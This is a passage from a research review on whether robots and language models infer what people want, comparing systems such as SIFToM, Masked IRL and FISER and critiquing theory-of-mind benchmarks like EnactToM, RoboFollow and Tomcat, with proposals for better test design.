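| Transcript and Llama | 64% | 27% | 50% |
| Transcript corrected with what the robot saw, and Llama | 66% | 27% | 58% |
| Her actions alone | 44% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemini Pro with speech and her actions | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 36% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 39% | 100% |

Speedup is how much longer the person would have taken alone than with the robot's help. A speedup of 36% means the pair took about 74% of the time the person would have needed alone.

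SIFToM beat Gemini Pro, which Ying and colleagues describe as a much larger model. The comparison with Llama, the first system in the table, is better evidence for the inference itself, because both systems used the same transcripts and language model. Adding inverse planning raised accuracy by 10 points in the simulator and 33 in the videos. The extra visual information can't explain all of this gain, because accuracy rose by 2 and 8 points when a language model used that information only to correct the transcript.

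The lead in the breakfast videos is less certain than it looks because it amounts to only seven of 36 videos, with 30 right answers (83%) against Gemini Pro's 23 (64%). The breakfasts also suited inverse planning unusually well, because there were only a few to choose from. Her actions alone revealed the right task 64% of the time, compared with 44% in the simulated homes. The simulated homes had more combinations of items and quantities, and the lead over Gemini Pro there was only 4 percentage points, though it was still statistically significant because there were so many recordings.

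When SIFToM chose the wrong task in the simulator, that task still contributed to the pair's goal 70% of the time, compared with less than 40% for the other systems. The people who took the test never chose an unhelpful task, and their usual mistake was to bring the wrong number of something. SIFToM slowed the person down noticeably in 10% of trials, and the other systems did so in more than 18%.

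When given only the speech, Gemini Pro transcribed it more accurately than the software that SIFToM uses, getting 27% of the words wrong rather than 39%. With no other information, though, both transcripts led to the right task 64% of the time. These error rates count a harmless missing filler word the same as a wrong noun that can ruin the request.

These tests measured whether the systems understood the request. The robot that fetched the cereal, a four-legged Spot with an arm, was an unscored demonstration. SIFToM also needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, which Ying and colleagues give as one of its main limitations. Because it commits to the single most likely task, it lacks the safeguard that made CLIPS choose the door that kept both gems within reach.

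### Choosing what matters in a demonstration

A person can also show a robot what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which scores each situation by her standards. But one demonstration usually fits many reward functions. If she guides a robot arm carrying coffee in a wide curve around a laptop, she may want the cup away from the laptop, away from her own chair, or close to the wall.

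Adding a few words helps only if they are specific, but people often say things like "stay away from that". *Masked IRL* (2025), by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, uses a language model to interpret both the words and the demonstration. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues describe the model as comparing the person's demonstration with a reference movement to recover what the instruction leaves unstated. Here, it might find that her path differs from the direct one mainly near the laptop, and expand the instruction to "stay away from the laptop".

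The language model also produces a mask, which marks the parts of the robot's situation that matter for this preference. In the coffee example, the mask would keep the distance to the laptop and leave out the height of the cup and the distance to the wall. During training, a penalty called the masking loss reduces any change in the reward function's score that comes only from something the mask leaves out, such as raising the cup by ten centimetres. The robot can then disregard a coincidence in the demonstration, such as her holding the cup low, without seeing more demonstrations in which she held it high.

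The result depends on which features the language model marks as relevant. If the person also held the cup low on purpose, so that it wouldn't spill far, a mask that leaves out height teaches the robot to ignore something she cares about. As in the obedience simulations by Milli and colleagues, missing a relevant feature is more dangerous than keeping an extra one. A cautious designer would therefore have the language model leave out only what is clearly irrelevant.

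*Masked IRL* does not exactly match any one design. As in FISER, the language model makes the instruction explicit beforehand, but the robot learns a score for situations rather than a single task. Such a score suits requests about how to do something, which a system that only names an object cannot represent.

### Going straight to actions

A network that maps instructions directly to actions may still infer what the person wants. Wan and colleagues' small network, when trained only on actions, succeeded at 55% of the level 2 tasks. The request alone doesn't specify what to do in those tasks, so the network presumably used the person's earlier actions, although nothing in its design represented the person's goal. GPT-4 Turbo with FISER's explicit steps succeeded at 36%. Training on relevant examples therefore contributed more than making the inference explicit, although doing both gave the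 best results.

Vision-language-action models learn from recordings of robot movements paired with instructions, so what they can learn about intent depends on those pairs. If a recording of a robot picking up a red key always comes with the words "pick up the red key", nothing in the training teaches the model to take into account who is asking or why. For that, it would need recordings in which the same words led to different actions depending on what the person had been doing beforehand.

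The experiments on HandMeThat don't test this directly, because their models received text and chose from a list of actions, without cameras or motors. PaLM-E, a 2023 model that Hosseynzadeh and colleagues mention, is closer to a vision-language-action model. It takes in images and the robot's own state alongside the words, so a robot can use information that CEMIR's invented pictures cannot provide, such as where the person is standing. The robot still has to infer what that person wants. Even with a camera, it could not have worked out which object was meant by "that" without also following what she was doing.

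Hidden inferences are hard to check, even when they work. If a network produces only movements, the first sign of a misunderstanding is the robot reaching for the wrong object. FISER outputs the inferred task before the robot moves, so a person or another program can check it, and a designer can tell whether a failure came from misunderstanding the request or from poor planning. A system that keeps probabilities for several tasks can also calculate whether a question is worth interrupting the person.

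FISER's explicit step also creates a risk, because it reduces a request to one task and discards everything else. If the person said "pass me that book, carefully, the cover is loose", the planning module would receive only the task of passing the book, without the warning about the cover. A network that keeps the whole request throughout could use that warning.

### What the systems represent about the person

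None of these systems keeps a record of what the person believes.

| System | Where it infers intent | What it represents about her |
|---|---|---|
| FISER | In an explicit step before planning | The task she wants done, and optionally her subgoal |
| CEMIR | Inside the language model, with added descriptions and pictures | Neither goal nor beliefs in explicit form |
| SIFToM | In inverse planning combined with a language model | The joint goal and plan |
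| *Masked IRL* | In a language model and then a learned reward function | Her preferences |
| SayCan | Nowhere visible, since it scores subtasks against the instruction | Neither |
| Networks trained only on actions | Nowhere visible | Neither in explicit form |

In the terms used here, FISER and SIFToM have first-order theory of mind for goals only, which is enough for the tasks they were tested on. Ying and colleagues assume that the person and the robot both see the state of the world. Wan and colleagues model a person who acts rationally towards her goal, and their model does not allow her to be mistaken about where things are.

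Leaving out beliefs could make SIFToM's inference harmful in a real kitchen. Suppose someone moved the cereal from the cupboard to a drawer while the principal was out, and the cupboard now holds only pasta. She walks to the cupboard for the cereal, doesn't see it, and asks the robot for it over the noise of the fan. SIFToM would calculate the best route to each item's actual location. Walking to the cupboard fits pasta much better than cereal, so if the transcript was unclear, the robot might offer her the ingredients for pasta. A robot that ignored her actions and guessed from the sound alone would be more likely to bring the cereal.

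## Tests of whether machines infer intent or follow surface cues

A system such as SIFToM keeps no record of a person's beliefs, but the language model inside it may still answer questions about beliefs correctly. However, a model can state that someone thinks the key is on the table and then behave as if she knew it was in the drawer. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on the answers functional theory of mind. A robot that fetches keys needs the functional kind, but most tests of language models measure the literal kind.

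### Questions about mental states

Researchers usually give a model a short story, often a version of the misplaced-object task for children, and ask what a character thinks or will do. Saad and colleagues summarise the dispute over the results. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 reasoned much as people do in some of these tasks, though not in subtler ones. Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of stories and found that GPT-4 was better than people at understanding irony and hints but not at spotting a faux pas. Street and colleagues asked questions from second to sixth order and reported that GPT-4 could answer those too.

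GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 struggled with false-belief stories when Tomer Ullman changed them slightly by rewording them or adding irrelevant details. Verma and colleagues found that small changes in context also considerably lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on cases about people and robots. The models may have learned that the character in such stories usually looks in the object's original location, instead of working out what the character had seen.

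Strachan and colleagues reported that people also fail altered stories, perhaps because they hold on to their original belief despite contrary evidence. This weakens the sceptics' argument, since nobody concludes from these mistakes that people lack theory of mind. But models' high scores on the original stories are still weak evidence of theory of mind if recognising a familiar pattern is enough to pass.

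Cuzzolin judges that most authors reach sceptical conclusions, but much of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and earlier models. In a more recent test, Juneja and colleagues had models play through a household task, then asked them about other agents' beliefs, such as what state one agent thinks the fridge is in. Gemini-Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 answered 44% to 63% of these questions correctly on one set of tasks and 18% to 34% on another.

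These scores can't be fairly compared with GPT-4's better results on stories, because a story sets out who saw what in a paragraph, whereas these models had to keep track of it over many turns. The main results also predate stronger models, and they include no human scores, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

### The same request with different beliefs

A better test keeps the words constant and changes only what the characters know. Lombardi and Lenci did this with 40 short scenarios, one of which involves a request to open a window with a broken handle. Each scenario has five versions, which differ in who knows about the obstacle and in whether the listener knows what the speaker knows. They had GPT-4o-mini play the listener and choose one of four actions, rather than asking it what the speaker meant. For example, if only the speaker knows about the handle, the listener should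 try to open the window.

GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. This result applies to only one small model from 2024, and some of the expected answers are debatable. When both characters know about the handle but the listener doesn't know that the speaker knows, the listener is expected to explain the problem. When the listener does know this, it is expected to treat the remark as a real question instead of a request. A person might say much the same thing in both cases. The design is still good, because a model that reacts only to the words will choose the same action in all five versions and so get some wrong.

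### Twenty requests for help

Saad and colleagues tested action more directly, in the Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle. They made 20 scenarios by combining instructions with 16 maps adapted from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Eight of the instructions are clear, six are incomplete and six are ambiguous. In each scenario, a scripted principal walks a few steps and speaks. The helper must then work out which gem she wants and list the steps both of them should take.

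The helpers were 52 students and an agent called Tomcat. Each student did 10 scenarios. Tomcat ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemma-3-27B and received the map as text, with one of two prompts. The commonsense prompt contained the rules and two solved problems, nearly the same information the students had. The other prompt contained seven worked examples with the reasoning written out, and extra rules, such as an instruction to infer the gem from the principal's movement, her words and the map.

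| | Right goal | Optimal actions | Plan in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 86% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, commonsense prompt | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85% | 93% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, commonsense prompt | 60% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, commonsense prompt | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, worked examples | 30% | 51% | 30% |

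Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 perform comparably to people when given worked examples. But each model tried each of the 20 scenarios only once per prompt. GPT-4o's 85% means it succeeded on 17, which puts it less than one scenario (five percentage points) ahead of the students. That result is statistically compatible with any true success rate from about 62% to 97%, so GPT-4o could be well below or well above people on puzzles of this kind. Researchers would need about 250 scenarios to measure its success rate to within five percentage points.

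The claim of parity rests on finding no statistically significant difference, but a test with only 20 scenarios can miss even a large one. With the commonsense prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 percentage points below the students, a gap of four scenarios, and that difference was also just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The evidence that the longer prompt helped GPT-4o is better. The reported test result implies that GPT-4o gained eight scenarios and lost one, which would rarely happen by chance. Gemma rose from one scenario to six (5% to 30%) and DeepSeek-R1 from 12 to 16, but neither change was significant. The longer prompt adds rules as well as examples, so the rules may explain some of the improvement.

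Those rules and examples make the comparison with people uneven. The students saw two solved problems and got no advice about inferring the gem from movement. When GPT-4o had nearly the same information, it scored 30 points lower than they did. The researchers also chose seven examples because adding more didn't improve the results. If they checked this on the same 20 scenarios, the 85% is somewhat inflated.

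It is also unclear whether the examples taught the models to reason about the principal's plan or to follow a simple rule: find the gem behind the door she mentions, and bring a key for every locked door on the way. A model could use that rule to solve the puzzle with the red and yellow doors without reasoning about the principal's mind.

Tomcat's judgments of whether each instruction was clear give some reason to doubt that it inferred intent. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o, with the commonsense prompt, labeled all 20 instructions unclear. With worked examples, it still labeled five of the eight clear instructions unclear. It therefore caught every unclear instruction mainly because it labeled nearly all 20 that way.

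Other mistakes had nothing to do with inferring what the principal was thinking. In one scenario, the principal says "Give me a red key for this door?", but two red doors stand between her and the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other. Gemma usually followed the request literally and produced no plan for reaching the gem.

People did worst on a scenario with two red keys, one within easy reach and one locked behind a blue door. The principal walks towards a blue key and asks, "Can you go get the red key?" She means the key within reach, because she plans to open both a blue door and a red one. Only 56% of the students identified her goal, and some tried to get the locked key. The principal is scripted, so the researchers decided her goal, and no one can ask her what she meant. Nearly half of the students missed that goal, which may simply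 mean that the request supports another reading.

### When the scene gives the task away

Tomcat at least had to process the instruction to write its answer, but a vision-language-action model can do well in a test without using the words. If every training picture of a cup beside a saucer came with the instruction to put the cup on the saucer, the robot could learn the task from the pictures alone. It would then do the same thing even if the instruction were blank.

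Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this problem with what they call scene entropy. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which task is wanted when only the starting scene is known. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, it is

*H* = Σ (*K*ₛ / *K*) × log₂ *K*ₛ

*K*ₛ is the number of tasks that share scene *s*, and *K* is the total number of tasks. A scene with only one task adds nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six starting scenes. Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four, which gives 3.78 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. By the same measure, the established benchmark LIBERO has 0.88 bits, less than the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tasks.

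Guo and colleagues further trained nine existing robot policies (networks that choose a robot's movements) on 3,750 recorded episodes from these scenes. Seven were vision-language-action models and two were world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. They then tested the policies at four levels. At the first, scenes and instructions resemble the training data. At the other three, the objects swap places, the instruction combines familiar words in a new way, or both.

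The intent score records whether the robot goes for the object, place or movement that the instruction names, even if it then drops the object. The table averages this score over four types of scene, which test spatial relations, object properties, ways of moving and simple logic.

| | Familiar | Objects swapped | New word combinations | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
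| π0.5 with a blank instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| Motus (a world-action model) | 67.7 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |

π0.5 did use the words, since its score on familiar scenes collapsed when the instructions were blank. But the drop in the other columns suggests that it treated each sentence as a label for a particular movement. In the scenes about spatial relations, π0's score fell from 98% to 0% when the objects swapped places. Guessing would probably have succeeded occasionally, so π0 had apparently learned to go to a fixed spot whenever it received a certain sentence.

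This may be due to the training as much as to the policies. If "the block to the left of the cup" was always in the same spot during training, a policy could fit the data as well by learning to go to that spot as by learning what "left" means. Guo and colleagues tried more demonstrations, more ways of wording each instruction and longer training. In the object-property scenes, using five wordings instead of one raised π0.5's score from 42% to 53% when both the layout and the words changed, but large gaps remained. They did not try training with more varied layouts, which seems the most obvious remedy.

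Building a robot policy on a language model with better vision did not make the policy reliable. The language model inside π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects in a scene, while Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. Yet a policy built on Qwen scored 68% on familiar object-property scenes and 6% after the objects swapped places. Qwen answered the questions before it learned to control a robot, and the robot training may have damaged its understanding. Mixing questions about images into that training to prevent such damage did not help.

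*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between the information in a network and the robot's actions. When an instruction named a visible object other than the one originally paired with the scene, all the policies tested still mostly picked up the original object. A simple statistical readout could identify the requested object from the network's internal activity, but that information had little influence on the movement.

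Both studies test the more basic ability to follow explicit instructions, not the ability to infer an unspoken goal. A robot that doesn't reliably follow the words "red key" can't work out that the speaker also needs a yellow one. There is little evidence from physical robots so far. In Guo and colleagues' pilot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones, but the new instructions also involved different tasks.

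### Acting on what a partner knows

EnactToM tests whether models act on what others know. Two or three AI agents usually share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may have to open a fridge and make sure a teammate in another room knows it is open.

A program wrote the 300 tasks, and automatic checks removed the flawed ones. One check gave every agent all the private information. If the agents still failed, the check removed the task, because the problem was probably moving around the house rather than differences in what each agent knew.

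Each model played every task three times. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agents completed the task and the percentage in which they answered the belief questions correctly.

| | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions right | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
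| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. They conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

The hard tasks exaggerate this gap. The program wrote them from examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This selects for failure at acting but not at answering. On the standard tasks, where 80% of the examples were failures, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The score of zero also adds little information beyond the averages. If attempts were independent, a model that completes 6.7% of them would complete three in a row on only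 about one in 3,300 tasks, and the published percentages imply that each set had 40.

Completing a task also requires many correct steps from every agent, while a belief question requires one answer. In 112 of the 300 tasks, the formal goal requires only that one agent learn a fact, which the paper counts as zeroth order.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In eight cases, an agent did its job but never told the teammate who needed to know. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In another task, only one agent knew which table to use. It first messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. A household robot that moved the key without telling anyone would make the same kind of mistake.

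Sometimes the right response to a false belief is to do nothing. In *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches a simulated person, David, in a changing home. Someone moves David's apple to the refrigerator, but David still believes it is where he left it. The robot should stay silent until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then bring it to him. A robot therefore can't score well by correcting every false belief it notices.

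General vision-language models intervened correctly less than 12.05% of the time and had a task accuracy below 3.80%. A system that kept separate tables of the facts and of each person's beliefs intervened correctly 36.63% of the time and had a task accuracy of 14.36%. The improvement supports keeping an explicit record of beliefs, but part of it may come from the system's separate component for deciding when to reason or act.

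### What a convincing test needs

A test can show that a robot infers intent only if the scene allows several possible goals. Otherwise the robot may succeed without using anything the person says. An easy way to check for this is to run the test without the instruction, as Guo and colleagues did.

The test should also include matched cases that differ only in what the principal believes. In the earlier example, someone moved the principal's red key from the kitchen table to a drawer while she was out. Suppose they also left a blue key on the table. She returns to a doorway from which she can't see the table and asks for "the key on the table", meaning the red key. In the matched case, she sees the swap before she asks, so she means the blue key. The kitchen, her position and her words are the same in both cases when she asks.

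A robot that matches words to objects brings the blue key in both cases, so it gets half of the requests right, an average that may look respectable. If the researchers instead count only pairs in which both answers are right, that robot scores zero, and one that picks a key at random scores 25%.

Finally, the principals should be real people. A scripted principal, as in the CLIPS experiments, favours a robot built on the same assumptions about people as the script. Researchers can give a real person a gem to collect before she says anything, so that the right answer doesn't depend on how they interpret her words. She can also be vague or mistaken in ways that nobody anticipated.

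| Test | Several plausible goals per scene | Matched cases that differ only in belief | Real people as principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Inference | Yes | No, both players see the whole map | No |
| RoboFollow | Yes, but the instruction names the right one | No | No |
| EnactToM | Partly, since some agents have private goals | Partly, since a check reveals all the information to everyone | No |
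| MindHelper | Partly, since some goals are unstated | Partly, since a false belief may or may not matter | No |
| Lombardi and Lenci's requests | Yes, two readings of one remark | Yes | No |

EnactToM's check changes what the acting agent knows as well as what its partners know, so it is not a matched case. An agent may do better only because it has more information itself.

None of these tests involved real people giving the instructions, though some of the assistants described earlier did help real people. The GOMA study came closest to what is needed, because its 12 participants lacked information that the robot had. But it did not compare matched cases, and 12 people are too few to show how well a robot handles different kinds of false belief.

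Matched cases are harder to arrange with real people. Someone who has watched the swap may ask for "the blue key", which tells the robot which key to bring without any reasoning about her beliefs. Researchers could tell participants to describe objects only by their location, but this would make their speech less natural. Or they could let people speak freely, randomly assign who sees the swap, and compare how often the robot brings the right key to each group. They could then replay each recorded request to the robot, reversing whether the speaker saw the swap. If the robot brings the same key both times, it is responding to her words rather than her beliefs.
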